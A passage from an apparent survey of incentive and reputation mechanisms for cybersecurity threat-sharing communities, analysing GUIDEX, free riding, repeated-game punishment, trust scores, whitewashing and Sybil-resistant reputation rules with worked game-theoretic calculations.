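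In the simulation that bears most directly on free riding, three members with trust values of 1.0 help one another until day 200, when one of them stops. The help it receives falls quickly and settles at a low level. Under the allocation rule, it ends up with the minimum of 1 answer a day from each neighbour, or 2 in total instead of 20. The other two now get 19 answers a day from each other, compared with 20 in total before, so they lose very little by punishing the free rider.

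Unlike the equilibrium formulas, this simulation shows that members can detect a free rider just by counting answers, without a central authority and before anyone's trust value changes. But the researchers programmed the free rider to stop and the other two members to carry on with the protocol.

A larger simulation is harder to interpret because one of its published dimensions is presumably wrong. It scattered 100 members at random over a square 100 units wide and connected those within 5 units of each other. Half the members had a capacity of 20 and half of 40, and trust values ranged from 0 to 1. Members with higher trust values tended to receive more help, most clearly in the group with a capacity of 40. Zhu and colleagues explain that members with a capacity of 20 spend most of it on their neighbours' minimums. They would need more than ten neighbours each to do so, but in the published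 layout members would have fewer than one on average, and nearly half would have none.

The 2009 version has a similar problem. In its three-member test, each member has a capacity of 20 and may ask for at most 10. Every member could therefore meet both neighbours' requests in full, so trust would make no difference, yet the paper reports that it did. The paper also used the same layout of 100 members, with capacities of 10 and 20, and did not test free riding or false requests. All the evidence for GUIDEX in both papers comes from simulations, with no real detectors.

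### Would a selfish member follow the rule?

The central claim of GUIDEX is that it makes free riding unattractive. Its theorem assumes that each member tries to maximise its neighbours' satisfaction, weighted by trust and help received. This goal leaves out the member's own security and the burden of answering questions. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they assume members join intending to help and follow the protocol apart from adjusting its settings. They call the result "reciprocal incentive compatible", meaning that a member gives a neighbour more help when the neighbour gives it more. The theorem does not show that honest behaviour is each member's best choice, which is the usual meaning of incentive compatible.

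A selfish member would weigh the answers it receives against the effort of answering others. On any one day, its neighbours have already set their quotas, so it saves effort by answering as few questions as possible. If every member reasons this way, they all give the minimum, as in the ten-member example where nobody shares.

Over a longer period, a selfish member surrounded by GUIDEX users has a reason to help. Zhu and colleagues varied one member's capacity from 3 to 30 while keeping the other two at 20 and all trust values at 1.0. The help the member received rose roughly in line with its capacity. The allocation rule gives this result when α is 100.

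| Questions the member answers a day | Answers it receives a day |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 11.1 |
| 20 | 20 |
| 30 | 27.7 |

A member who answers 20 questions instead of none receives 18 more answers. That is worthwhile if the benefit of receiving an answer is at least 1.1 times the effort of giving one, and a program whose answers take only a little computing time easily meets this condition. This calculation supports GUIDEX better than the theorem does, but it holds only if the member cares enough about later days and its neighbours follow the rule. Such a member would also have no reason to divide its help exactly as GUIDEX prescribes. It would help the neighbour who returns the most for the next answer, who may not be the one who has given the most so far.

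Other research assumes that members are selfish. *A Game Theoretic Framework for Incentives in P2P Systems* studies file-sharing networks in which a member's benefit rises with its own contribution, and warns that members are likely to manipulate any incentive system. In *Truthfulness of a Proportional Sharing Mechanism in Resource Exchange*, Cheng, Deng and colleagues study a mechanism in which members divide their resources in proportion to what they receive from each neighbour. They prove that one form of manipulation, misreporting how much a member has to share, does not leave that member better off. GUIDEX approaches this proportional rule when all trust values are equal, the minimum is close to 0 and α is large. A later paper on the same question, *Truthfulness of a Network Resource-Sharing Protocol*, notes that proportional sharing leads to a market equilibrium, as if the members were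 trading with one another.

These results make it more plausible that a selfish member would share its full capacity under GUIDEX. They do not cover whether a member would choose to run the protocol, or what happens when trust values differ.

Experience with BitTorrent is a reason for caution. Users of this file-sharing system upload pieces of a file to others to download faster themselves. In *BitTorrent is an Auction*, Levin, LaCurts and colleagues report that many had long believed the system was robust against manipulation, until experiments showed that it gave users no incentive to follow the protocol. They argue that it works more like an auction than tit-for-tat. A detector network might fare better, since its members are fewer and deal with one another for longer, but nobody has run GUIDEX with members who were free to change the software.

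A free rider could also exploit the guaranteed minimum by joining many neighbours and collecting 1 answer a day from each. With 20 neighbours, it would get as many answers as an honest member gets in the three-member network. Zhu and colleagues reply that every neighbour asks for a minimum in return, so a member with many neighbours owes many answers. This deters only members who meet these obligations, and the network has to rely on its members to remove those who ignore them.

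### Newcomers and weak detectors

A new member has given no help and has no trust value. In GUIDEX, members start by dividing their capacity evenly and then apply the rule. The even start is generous to newcomers, and also to free riders who keep rejoining as newcomers. Fung and colleagues use a stricter system, in which a newcomer spends ten days on probation and members ignore its opinions until the period ends. Each prospective neighbour sends it about ten test questions a day, so it has to answer about 100 before that neighbour gives its opinion any weight. Their simulations suggest why probation lasts this long. With ten tests a day, a member needs about ten days to estimate how often a detector misses attacks. It needs about a month with two tests a day and about three days with 50.

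After probation, cooperation needs the consent of both sides, and weak detectors have difficulty keeping good partners. Fung and colleagues simulated 100 detectors that raised false alarms at the same rate but missed between 10% and 50% of attacks. On day 25, detectors of all accuracy levels were working together, but by day 200 they had formed groups of similar accuracy. Partnerships between the most accurate detectors lasted about 180 days on average, while those between the most and the least accurate ended almost immediately.

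The sorting makes sense from the strong members' side. In simulations in Fung's *Design and Management of Collaborative Intrusion Detection Networks* (2013), a detector needed to consult only two neighbours with an expertise of 0.8, on a scale from 0 to 1, to keep its losses from wrong decisions below a certain level. It needed 15 neighbours with an expertise of 0.5, and with neighbours at 0.3 it could not reach the target even by consulting nearly 20.

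In the study by Fung and colleagues, every detector, including the weak ones, had much lower losses with collaboration than without it. Strong and weak detectors did about equally well when each had eight fixed partners chosen at random, but the strong ones did much better when partnerships required mutual consent. Fung and colleagues count this as an incentive, since a detector that improves its knowledge will get better partners. However, a small firm may have no way to improve its detector.

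Weak detectors that stay in a mixed GUIDEX network have less reason to contribute. In the three-member simulation, the member with a trust value of 0.2 receives about 7 answers a day if it gives 20, and 2 if it gives none. Giving 20 answers therefore gains it fewer than 5, so contributing is worthwhile only if an answer is worth more than four times the effort of giving one. Weak detectors need help most, so they may well value it that highly, but they receive the least under this rule.

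Reciprocity also assumes that each side has something the other wants. *Information Sharing in Networks of Strategic Agents* (2013) points out that tit-for-tat between neighbours fails when only one is interested in what the other knows. A specialist in attacks on power stations may be very useful to a small utility that has nothing to offer in return. Under GUIDEX, the specialist would give the utility little more than the minimum, even if the utility were generous to everyone else in the network.

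## Repeated dealings and mutual ratings

In GUIDEX, a member acting alone can punish a free rider by answering fewer of its questions. A threat report usually goes to the whole community, so punishing a member who sends none takes a joint response. The members must notice that someone is not sending reports, agree on who is responsible and care enough about future reports for the punishment to matter.

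### What a member risks by holding back

Suppose the ten members in the example choose every month instead of once, with no fixed last month. (If everyone knew which month was the last, nobody would share in it, so nobody would have a reason to share in the month before, and so on back to the first.) They adopt a rule that game theorists call grim trigger, under which everyone shares until somebody holds back, and after that nobody shares again.

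A member values a gain next month at d times the same gain now, where d is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. A member who shares every month gets 6 + 6d + 6d² + …, which adds up to 6/(1 − d). A member who holds back gets 9 this month and 0 from then on. Sharing is at least as good if

6/(1 − d) ≥ 9, or d ≥ 1/3

The threat is credible, because once sharing has stopped, nobody gains by resuming alone.

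The discount factor also covers the chance that the relationship ends. *Looking for Bidding Teammates* (2026), which applies the same trigger to reviewers who inflate each other's scores, defines the factor as time discounting multiplied by the probability that the relationship continues to the next round. A firm that discounts money at 10% a year has a monthly factor of about 0.99 from time discounting alone. If a fifth of the members also leave each year, d falls to about 0.97, still far above 1/3.

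This assumes that the others always notice. In practice, a member who holds back looks much like one who had nothing to report that month. Let q be the probability that the others notice, and suppose sharing continues if they don't. Holding back once is then worth

9 + d(1 − q) · 6/(1 − d)

and sharing is at least as good if

d ≥ 1/(1 + 2q)

The threshold for d is 0.5 when q is 0.5 and about 0.83 when q is 0.1. A member with a monthly d of 0.97 would share even if the others noticed silence only 2% of the time. But if members have something to report only once a year, the yearly d of about 0.73 applies, and q has to be at least 0.19 for them to share.

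### What false accusations do

The calculation leaves out honest members whom the others wrongly suspect. Suppose this happens to each honest member with probability ε every month. If ε is 1%, ten honest members get through a month without a false accusation 90% of the time, so under grim trigger sharing collapses after about ten months on average, although nobody has held back. The condition becomes

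d ≥ 1 / [(1 − ε)⁹ · (1 + 2q − 3ε)]

When q is 0.1, an ε of 1% raises the threshold from 0.83 to 0.94. An ε of 2% raises it above 1, so no amount of patience is enough. Members who expect sharing to end soon anyway have little to lose by holding back.

False accusations reduce the value of membership even when the threat works. With d = 0.95 and ε = 1%, membership is worth a steady 2.1 a month instead of 6.

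### What firms can see of one another

*Using Private and Public Assessments in Security Information Sharing Agreements* (Naghizadeh and Liu, 2016) studies whether sharing can continue despite both kinds of error. In each period of its model, every firm either discloses all its security information or conceals some. The firms face the same temptation as in the ten-member example, which is a special case of the model.

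Firms cannot inspect each other's records, so each judges from the others' outward security whether they have disclosed everything. A firm suspects another that is concealing something with probability α, which is above one half. It suspects one that has disclosed everything with probability ε, perhaps after finding a flaw that the discloser itself had missed. These judgments are private, and each firm's errors are independent of the others'.

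Acting on private impressions causes trouble because firms often disagree about who has cheated. Suppose each firm has a 0.7 chance (α) of suspecting a firm that conceals a breach and a 0.05 chance (ε) of suspecting an honest one. If one of ten firms conceals a breach, all nine others suspect it only 4% of the time, and typically about six do. If those six stop sharing, the remaining three see firms holding back for no apparent reason and may punish the wrong ones. An honest firm has a 37% chance of being suspected by at least one other. A suspicious firm therefore can't tell whether others will also punish the suspect or will treat its own withholding as an offense.

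Awaya and Krishna (2019), in *Communication and cooperation in repeated games*, prove that in their model players with private signals cannot cooperate unless they communicate. People in laboratories do somewhat better. Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2015), in *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games*, found that players of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a two-player version of the temptation to hold back, sustained cooperation even with noisy private signals. But Dvorak and Fehrler (2024), in *Negotiating Cooperation under Uncertainty*, found in a similar experiment that communication made cooperation more stable. Talking beforehand was enough when players could see each other's actions, but with noisy signals cooperation was stable only if they could talk before every round.

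### Pooling impressions on a platform

Naghizadeh and Liu's first remedy is a common platform where every firm posts its impressions of the others at the end of each period. Firms decide whether to share in the next period based only on these posts. Because they all respond to the same evidence, they can punish the same firm at the same time.

Pooling also improves the evidence. In the example, if the firms act only when at least five of the nine others suspect a firm, they catch a concealing firm 90% of the time instead of 70%, and wrongly condemn an honest one about once in 30,000 periods instead of once in 20. These figures assume that the firms' errors are independent, but if all nine rely on the same commercial security rating, they make the same mistakes.

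Firms might post false impressions of one another. Naghizadeh and Liu avoid this problem by letting a firm's posts affect only the other firms' future payoffs, never its own, so the firm gains nothing by either lying or being honest. A firm that would profit from seeing a rival shut out still has a reason to lie, but the model does not include that motive. The platform also needs at least three firms, so that a third can judge when two accuse each other.

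### A public rating

The second remedy is an independent monitor, such as a government body or a research group, that publishes a rating of each firm's disclosure. The rating can be wrong, but every firm sees the same one, so even two firms can use it to coordinate.

Concealing saves a firm the disclosure cost L and raises its chance of a bad rating from ε to α. A bad rating therefore has to cost the firm at least

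L / (α − ε)

in future benefits. With L at 3, that is 4.6 if α is 0.7 and ε is 0.05, but only 3.4 if the monitor improves to 0.9 and 0.01. In Naghizadeh and Liu's two-firm example, a firm that alone gets a bad rating loses future benefits and the other firm gains some. The firms never suffer a punishment together, which keeps their combined payoff high. Some punishment still occurs even though both disclose everything, because the monitor makes mistakes.

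Naghizadeh and Liu prove that sufficiently patient firms can get close to full disclosure with either the platform or the rating. Their proof uses a folk theorem, which describes the average payoffs that patient players can sustain in an endlessly repeated game. It requires only that α and ε differ, so even an inaccurate rating would work in principle. They do not calculate how patient the firms must be, and they assume that monitoring is free. It is also still an equilibrium for no firm to share, so a platform makes sharing possible but cannot guarantee it.

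Members must not be able to choose which ratings others see. *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records* (2024) proves that players who can selectively show their past signals cannot sustain cooperation if they stay in the game long enough. An established member could hide a bad rating and still have plenty of good ones to show.

### How harsh the punishment should be

A community that controls who receives its reports can exclude the accused and keep sharing. The table compares three responses to an accusation when d is 0.95, q is 0.1 and ε is 1%, assuming a substitute fills any empty place.

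| Response to an accusation | What membership is worth per month |
|---|---|
| Everyone stops sharing for good | 2.1 |
| The community excludes the accused for good | 5.0 |
| The community excludes the accused for eight months | 5.6 |

All three deter members from holding back, and eight months is the shortest exclusion that does. No penalty of this kind can do much better, because an honest member loses at least 3ε/(q − ε) a month to mistaken punishment, or 0.33 here, which leaves 5.7. Impatient members need longer exclusions to deter them, but this minimum loss does not depend on patience, so a community can reduce it only by making more accurate accusations.

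A community can make exclusion uncertain instead of shortening it. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026), in *Repeated Games with Many Players*, describe "tolerant trigger strategies", in which players respond permanently to a bad signal, but only with some probability, set just high enough to deter misconduct.

Tit for tat is milder. In one version, the community shuts out the accused until it has sent its reports for a month while receiving none. The accused gets −3 that month instead of 6, a loss of 9. This deters holding back if

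9dq ≥ 3

If the others always notice, d must be at least 1/3, just as under grim trigger. But if q is 0.1, the left-hand side never exceeds 0.9, so even a very patient member would hold back. If d is 0.95, q must be at least 0.35. Tit for tat therefore suits exchanges that members can easily observe, such as the answers that GUIDEX members count.

This version has the advantage that the accusers keep receiving the accused member's reports. Exclusion cuts off those reports, so they may prefer to overlook a useful member's silence. But this version requires a wrongly accused member to accept the penalty. If the member retaliates, the two sides may take turns punishing each other long after the original mistake. Talking seems to help. Dvorak and Fehrler reported in a 2018 version of their study that it made players more lenient and forgiving.

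Another weakness of permanent punishment is that members may not stay ready to carry it out if they never have to. *Equilibrium Thresholds in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with State Costs* (2026) shows that grim trigger fails between two players if keeping a plan for punishment lowers a player's payoff even slightly, since each would drop the unused plan. In the paper's alternative, both players first withhold cooperation for a set number of rounds, then cooperate, and start over if either departs from this pattern. A community could similarly penalize established members by returning them to the probation period it uses for newcomers.

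### How large the group can be

If members always notice when someone doesn't share a report, a larger community is easier to sustain. In the example with N members, d must be at least 3/(N − 1). This threshold falls from 0.33 for ten members to 0.06 for fifty, because each additional member contributes a report worth 1 to everyone else. But reports in a large community often overlap. *Group size effect on cooperation in social dilemmas* (2014) concludes that size helps only if it raises the benefit of cooperating or lowers the cost.

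False accusations also become more frequent as the group grows. With an ε of 1%, a community of 100 honest members has no false accusations in only 37% of months, so sharing would soon end under a rule that stops it after one accusation. Sugaya and Wolitzky prove a more general result for groups in which each member's observed behaviour contains some independent error. If members can be punished only collectively, 1/(1 − d) has to grow exponentially with the size of the group to sustain cooperation. Punishing individuals requires far less patience, as long as the information about individuals grows with the membership.

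If a community audits a fixed number of members each month, full sharing becomes harder to sustain as the community grows. Suppose overlap keeps the payoff from full sharing at 6 and the gain from holding back at 3, however many members there are. The community audits one random member a month, and an audit always reveals whether that member has held back. With ten members, q is 0.1, and d must be at least 0.83 to sustain full sharing. With 100 members, q is 0.01 and d must be at least 0.98. Auditing ten of the 100 members each month lowers the minimum d back to 0.83.

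Large groups nearly always include a few members who never contribute. *Bad apples in symmetric repeated games* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2023) shows that voluntary contributions collapse in large groups if these members always do better than the average. The paper's real-life example is the Federation of Quebec Maple Syrup Producers, a government-approved cartel of more than 7,000 producers that monitors each member's sales and can fine violators or impound their syrup. A security community has no such powers, but it can withhold its reports from members who share nothing. These members do better than the average when the reports are public, but not when the community can shut them out.

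In the laboratory, cooperation can decline with group size well before a group reaches 100 members. In the repeated games of *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty* (2021), where cooperating cost $9, players initially cooperated 50.3% of the time in pairs and 3.5% of the time in groups of four. When cooperating cost $1, the rates were 79.2% in groups of four and 35.7% in groups of ten.

### Which silences get noticed

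Naghizadeh and Liu note that others may discover a firm's silence through outside security ratings, a business partner who reveals an incident, or the firm's absence from the community's meetings. These methods work much better for some threats than for others, though how much better is largely a matter of judgment.

Ransomware that closes a hospital's emergency department makes the news, so the other members know at once that the hospital has something to report. They can also suspect that a member is withholding a report on a phishing campaign that reached them all, but they need that report less. An intruder who copies customer records may go undetected for months, and the victim may then tell nobody. If the truth always emerges but takes a year, a member can withhold reports for a year before the others respond. Grim trigger then deters withholding only if d¹² is at least 1/3, which means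 a monthly d of at least about 0.91.

Failed attacks and privately written detection rules may leave no outward sign. For a member with a d of 0.95, even the threat of ending all sharing fails if q is below about 0.03. Punishment is therefore weakest when only one member has seen the attack, which is often when a report would be most useful.

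## Reputation scores and fake identities

A member who keeps quiet about an attack may go unnoticed, but one who answers questions or sends reports leaves a record. Other members can compare that record with the ground truth, which is whether a file or address was verified as malicious. They can use the result to calculate a trust value and decide how far to believe the member next time.

### From a record to a trust value

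The simplest formula is

(right + 1) / (right + wrong + 2)

A member with 8 right answers and 2 wrong ones gets a trust value of 9/12, or 0.75. This is the best estimate of the chance that the member's next answer will be right, if every chance from 0 to 1 seemed equally likely at the start. The formula in effect adds one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong one to each member's record, so a newcomer starts at 0.5, and a single right answer raises the trust value to 0.67 rather than 1.

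The estimate hides how much evidence lies behind it. A member with 10 right answers out of 10 scores 0.92, and one with 800 out of 1,000 scores 0.80, although the first may only have been lucky. Fung, Zhang and colleagues (2011), in *Dirichlet-Based Trust Management for Effective Collaborative Intrusion Detection Networks*, therefore subtract two standard deviations from the trust value before relying on it. With n answers and a trust value T, the cautious estimate is

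T − 2 · √(T(1 − T)/(n + 3))

This gives 0.76 for the member with ten answers and 0.77 for the one with a thousand, so the long record now ranks slightly higher.

Their system is for intrusion detectors that ask one another about suspicious files, as in GUIDEX. It also handles answers that are partly right. A detector replies with a risk level between 0 and 1, and the asker grades the reply by its distance from the correct level. Understating a risk lowers the grade more than overstating it, and a mistake lowers the grade more on an easy question than on a hard one. If the correct level is 0.5, then with the paper's simulation settings, a reply of 0.8 to a question of medium difficulty gets a grade of 0.37, and a reply of 0.2 gets 0.23. The reply of 0.8 would get 0.56 on a very hard question and 0.09 on a very easy one. The asker rounds each grade to one of ten levels and counts how many replies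 fall into each. The Dirichlet distribution in the paper's title extends the reasoning behind the simple formula from two outcomes to many.

Older answers also count for less. Each day the asker multiplies all its counts by a forgetting factor, which was 0.9 in the simulations, so an answer from a week ago counts for 0.48 of a new one and an answer from a month ago for 0.04. If the member with 8 right and 2 wrong answers earned that record a week ago and gives three wrong answers today, its trust value falls to 0.49, compared with 0.60 without the forgetting factor.

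### Questions with known answers

An asker often learns slowly, or never, whether an answer was right. Fung and colleagues let the asker check answers sooner by sending test questions disguised as real requests, like those in GUIDEX. The asker can build these questions from a database of known malware, past intrusions verified by an administrator, or attacks recently captured by a decoy computer. The asker can judge a question's difficulty by the age of the knowledge behind it, since most detectors recognise old malware.

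The asker relies only on neighbours whose cautious trust estimate is at least 0.8. Because tests take up everyone's time, it sends 10 or 20 test questions a day to each neighbour near that threshold and only 2 to each neighbour clearly above or below it. In a simulation with 30 neighbours of low, medium and high expertise, the trust values settled after about 30 days and separated the three groups.

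The asker must know the answer to a test, so most tests concern threats that somebody already understands. An attacker who joins the community can build a perfect record by answering these tests honestly, and lie only when a neighbour asks about the attacker's own new malware. No test will expose the lie unless a decoy has caught that malware.

### What a good score is worth

A high trust value gives a member's answers more weight in other members' decisions. In Fung and colleagues' 2011 system, the member asking a question averages the replies of its trusted neighbours, weighted by trust value. Influence alone is a poor reward because most members gain nothing from being believed. Attackers do gain from it, so a system that offers no other reward attracts them. Trust values can also determine how much help a member receives, as they do in GUIDEX.

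In *SWARM*, Boote and Gates propose rewarding people with access and status. In their design, which they had not built, volunteers analyse malware and write detection rules for it. Antivirus companies grade each rule on its simplicity, completeness, how few false alarms it raises and how quickly it arrived compared with others. Volunteers also earn points by answering beginners' questions. Beginners get old malware to practise on, and volunteers with higher scores hear about new samples sooner. Top scorers can show off their rank, and Boote and Gates hope some will get payments or jobs.

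Whether a score justifies the cost of reporting depends partly on how long it lasts. In the ten-member example, sending a report leaves the sender worse off by 3. Suppose the report raises the sender's score and thereby brings a benefit of b in the first month. If the effect on the score shrinks by a factor f each month and the discount factor is d, the report pays for itself when

b / (1 − d·f) ≥ 3

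With d at 0.95 and f at 0.9, b has to be at least 0.44. If the score instead fades by a tenth every day, f is only 0.04 and b has to be at least 2.9. Rapid fading protects against members who change for the worse, but it also removes most of the reward for past contributions.

There is some evidence that people care about their scores. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, cite two studies of eBay which suggest that negative comments lowered sellers' prices for at least some products, though positive comments had no clear effect. One buyer told them that, after a mix-up, a seller sent back more than the purchase price and asked the buyer not to leave a negative comment. Boote and Gates note that some programmers list their GitHub record on their professional profiles. But a bank cannot show most of its threat reports to just anyone, as a programmer can with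 code. Members of the Swiss sharing centre who hoped for a better reputation did not measurably share more.

### Earning trust in order to betray it

An attacker can behave well until others rely on it and then start lying. The effect is the same when an attacker takes over an honest member's computer.

Giving older answers less weight limits the damage a member can do by earning trust and then lying. If a member answers ten tests a day correctly for 50 days and then gets every one wrong, its trust value stays above 0.8 for another 12 days under the simple formula. With a forgetting factor of 0.9, it drops below 0.8 on the third day. Testing more often after wrong answers also helps. A highly trusted member normally gets only two tests a day, but two wrong answers on the first day of lying reduce the cautious estimate of its trust from nearly 1 to 0.77. The asker then stops relying on it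 and raises the number of tests to 20 a day, and by the end of the second day the trust value is 0.43.

Fung and colleagues simulated a detector with seven neighbours, one of which turned dishonest after 50 days. The detector's accuracy fell sharply on the first day and soon recovered. Recovery took much longer with an earlier scheme that weighted old and new evidence equally.

They also say that fading makes trust easy to lose and hard to regain. The first claim is right, but the second is wrong because old lies fade as fast as old honest answers. If the member in the example returns to honesty after three days of lying and still gets ten tests a day, its cautious estimate is back above 0.8 within a week.

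An attacker can therefore keep its neighbours' trust by limiting how often it lies. In one simulation, dishonest members lied for two days and then behaved well for six. A member that follows this pattern and gets 20 tests a day never has a cautious estimate above 0.77, so its neighbours always ignore it. This fits the paper's finding that the system still detected intrusions well when most members were dishonest. But if a member lies on only one day in eleven, its estimate never falls below 0.80, so its neighbours listen to it even on the day it lies.

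As another defence, Boote and Gates suggest comparing several volunteers' detection rules for the same malware. A single traitor's bad rule would then stand out, so an attack would need several traitors at once.

### Leaving a bad record behind

A member with a bad record can leave and return under a new name, which is known as whitewashing. Friedman and Resnick worked out how much this harms a community when new names are free.

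In their model, members meet in random pairs each period, and each member either cooperates or holds back. Both get 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both hold back. If only one cooperates, that member gets −1 and the other gets 2. After each period, a fraction α of the members leave and the same number of newcomers replace them. Everyone can see the full history of each name, but nobody can tell a newcomer from an old member with a new name.

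If names are permanent, members can cooperate with everyone except those who misbehaved in the previous period. A member who holds back gains 1 now but loses 2 next period if still there, so holding back brings no expected net gain as long as α, the chance of leaving before then, is at most one half. If new names are free, the offender returns as a newcomer and escapes the penalty.

The remedy is for newcomers to "pay their dues". A newcomer cooperates with an established member, who sometimes holds back anyway. Established members then do better than newcomers, so a good name is worth keeping. In a large community with few mistakes, the smallest probability of holding back that removes the temptation is

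1 / ((1 − α)(2 − α))

If a tenth of the members leave each period, this is 58%. The average payoff per period is

1 − α/(2 − α)

or 0.947, compared with 1 if everyone always cooperated. A typical member stays for ten periods and loses about 1.05 in the first one. It gets half of this back later, when it collects dues from others.

Friedman and Resnick prove that when α is below 0.3, no equilibrium in a community with free names can beat this average by any fixed amount, provided that members make mistakes with a small enough probability ε and the community is large compared with 1/ε. The result depends on these mistakes. If nobody ever made one, members could trust every newcomer and rely on grim trigger, or waive the dues after any period without an offence. But in a large community, practically every period contains a mistake.

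Dues also exist outside the model. When strangers trade cards for the game Magic by mail, they expect the one without a reputation to send first. The probation that Fung and colleagues impose on new detectors is another form of dues. In their 2011 simulations, a newcomer needed four or five days of good answers to reach a trust value of 0.8, which newcomers reached on the first day under the older scheme.

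Distrust of newcomers harms honest ones, and this may be more serious for a security community than Friedman and Resnick's model implies. A hospital that joins in the middle of an attack needs help immediately. Suspicion can also drive people away. Friedman and Resnick describe an online support group of about 400 parents where a girl invented a premature baby. The group began checking that its members were real parents, and the mistrust put some newcomers off.

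An entry fee can replace the dues, but a single fee rarely works for all members. Suppose money matters a hundred times less to rich members than to poor ones, and α is 0.1. The fee must be at least 111 to stop a rich member from misbehaving and rejoining, but a poor member gains only 10 from their entire membership, so they will not pay it.

Friedman and Resnick prefer to give each person one permanent pseudonym per community. To get one, a member creates a pseudonym, scrambles it and sends it to an intermediary with a request signed in the member's real name. The intermediary checks that this person has not asked before, then signs the scrambled pseudonym without being able to read it. The member unscrambles it, and the signature remains valid. Other members can verify that the pseudonym is genuine, but nobody else, including the intermediary, can tell whose it is. Because members distrust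 anyone without such a pseudonym, nobody can escape a bad reputation by taking a new name, and newcomers need not accept worse treatment until they prove themselves.

This would suit the many professionals who told Reittinger and colleagues in interviews that they wanted to stay anonymous within a trustworthy community. In a small industry group, though, the content of a report may still identify its sender.

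### One attacker posing as many members

The intermediary in this scheme has to know who people are. In *The Sybil Attack*, Douceur examines what a community can do without such an authority. In a Sybil attack, one attacker poses as many members. Douceur's members know each other only through messages, so two of them can directly prove that they are distinct only by doing something that one could not do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles in the time an ordinary computer takes to solve one. He proves four limits on this approach.

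| How members check newcomers | What an attacker can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| They set puzzles for all newcomers at the same moment | Present as many identities as its computing power is a multiple of the weakest member's | A computer 50 times as fast as the weakest can pose as 50 members |
| They set puzzles at different moments | Present any number, one after another | One ordinary computer can pose as thousands |
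| They accept anyone for whom q accepted identities vouch | Present any number, if there are at least q attackers or if they jointly have the resources of q + (number of attackers) of the weakest members | If q is 3, two attackers need the power of five weak computers |
| They accept vouching, but honest members test newcomers at different times | Present as many identities as q goes into the number of honest members | With 100 honest members and a q of 3, one weak computer can pose as 33 members |

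The third limit makes vouching dangerous, because attackers who control q accepted identities can use them to vouch for any number of others. Douceur concludes that a large community needs some authority to confirm identities, since its members will never have nearly equal resources or test everybody at once. The authority can be implicit, as when a system identifies computers by their internet addresses and so relies on the organisations that assign them.

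An ISAC is at little risk from this attack because it admits known companies, and the Swiss centre also checks its members' backgrounds. Open communities and communities of household devices are much more exposed.

Fung and colleagues rely on a certificate authority that allows one identity for each pair of user and machine. They add that an attacker would find it hard to earn trust for many identities. But an attacker with one good antivirus program can use it to answer the test questions for every identity, which weakens this second defence. Answering takes little computing time, as it must for the community to be practical.

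PhishTank collects reports of fraudulent websites, and anyone can submit a suspected site or vote on one. By about 2014, according to Boote and Gates, it had received over 1.8 million submissions and over seven million votes, or roughly four votes per submission. If all votes counted equally, five fake accounts could outvote everyone else on a typical site. An attacker could use them to get their own fraudulent pages marked as safe or a competitor's honest site marked as fraudulent. Giving more weight to users with long records would make fake accounts less useful, but it would concentrate power. PhishTank's ten most active contributors made most of its submissions, so weighting users by past submissions would make the system depend heavily on those ten staying honest and keeping their accounts secure.

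The COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition protected its list by normally relying on VirusTotal's scanners instead of votes. To manipulate the list, an attacker would have had to get fake scanners onto VirusTotal, which served as the implicit authority because it chooses which products to run. Under this rule, volunteers had little influence, whether they were real or fake.

### Scores that fake members cannot raise

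A community can try to calculate reputation scores in a way that makes fake members useless, instead of keeping them out. Many systems compute a member's score from the ratings that members give one another. Cheng and Friedman showed in 2005 which of these calculations can achieve this. Loiseau's 2016 lecture slides, *Network Economics*, summarise the results, drawing on the textbook chapter *Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems*.

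The main result is that no symmetric scoring rule is rank-sybilproof, meaning that under every such rule a member can in some situations move up the ranking by creating fake identities. In Traupman's definition, a rule is symmetric if relabelling the members changes no scores. PageRank, which Google developed to rank web pages by the links between them, is symmetric.

An attacker can tie for first place under a symmetric reputation rule by copying the whole community. Suppose A has the highest score in a community of A, B, C and an attacker. The attacker creates a fake copy of every member, and the copies rate each other exactly as the originals do. A symmetric rule cannot distinguish A from its copy, so both get the same score, and the attacker controls the copy. Loiseau gives a stronger result, that no symmetric rule is rank-sybilproof even if the attacker can create only one extra identity.

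Asymmetric rules start from a member whom the person calculating the scores already trusts. In one such rule, max-flow, trust flows from this member along the ratings like water through pipes, and each rating limits how much its pipe can carry. A member's score is the largest amount that can reach them. Suppose the starting member S rates X at 3 and B at 1, and X rates B at 3. Then X scores 3 and B scores 4, because B receives 3 through X and 1 directly from S.

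X cannot raise its own score with fake identities, because all flow to them must first pass through the pipe of width 3 from S. Max-flow is therefore value-sybilproof. But X can lower B's score by splitting into two unconnected identities, one that receives S's rating and another that gives B the rating of 3. Nothing flows through the second identity, so B's score falls to 1 and X ranks above B.

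A rule called PathRank prevents this too. It ranks members only by the length of the shortest chain of ratings from S to each of them, counting a high rating as a short step. If B's shortest chain runs through X, then X is closer to S and already ranks above B. X therefore cannot lower anyone who ranks above X, and fake identities cannot bring X closer to S. PathRank is both value-sybilproof and rank-sybilproof.

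PathRank achieves this by ignoring corroboration. A member with a hundred satisfied partners ranks no higher than one with a single equally short chain, although most people would consider the hundred partners better evidence. The quality of the scores also depends on the choice of S, the starting point. An ISAC could use its own staff, but members of a community without a centre would each have to start from someone they trust, and would get different rankings.

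Later work has not removed the difficulty. Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, study networks whose members do work for one another, and propose stricter requirements than Cheng and Friedman's for resisting the most profitable Sybil attacks. Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse (2022), in *MeritRank*, conjecture that a reputation system cannot be general-purpose, free of any trusted party and resistant to Sybil attacks all at once. Even unproven, the conjecture is useful advice for a security community, which usually has a trusted party available and does not need to do without one.

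### Collusion and false accusations

Real members can also conspire, and identity checks won't catch them. They may give the same false answer about a file or praise each other. They may also give an honest member bad ratings, which researchers call bad-mouthing.

Fung and colleagues' detectors avoid the last two problems by judging each neighbour only on their own tests, so conspirators cannot raise each other's trust values or lower anyone else's. In a simulation with 100 honest and 50 dishonest detectors, the honest ones ended up with few dishonest partners, and the dishonest ones mostly partnered with each other. The drawback is that every member has to test every neighbour itself and cannot learn from another member's bad experience.

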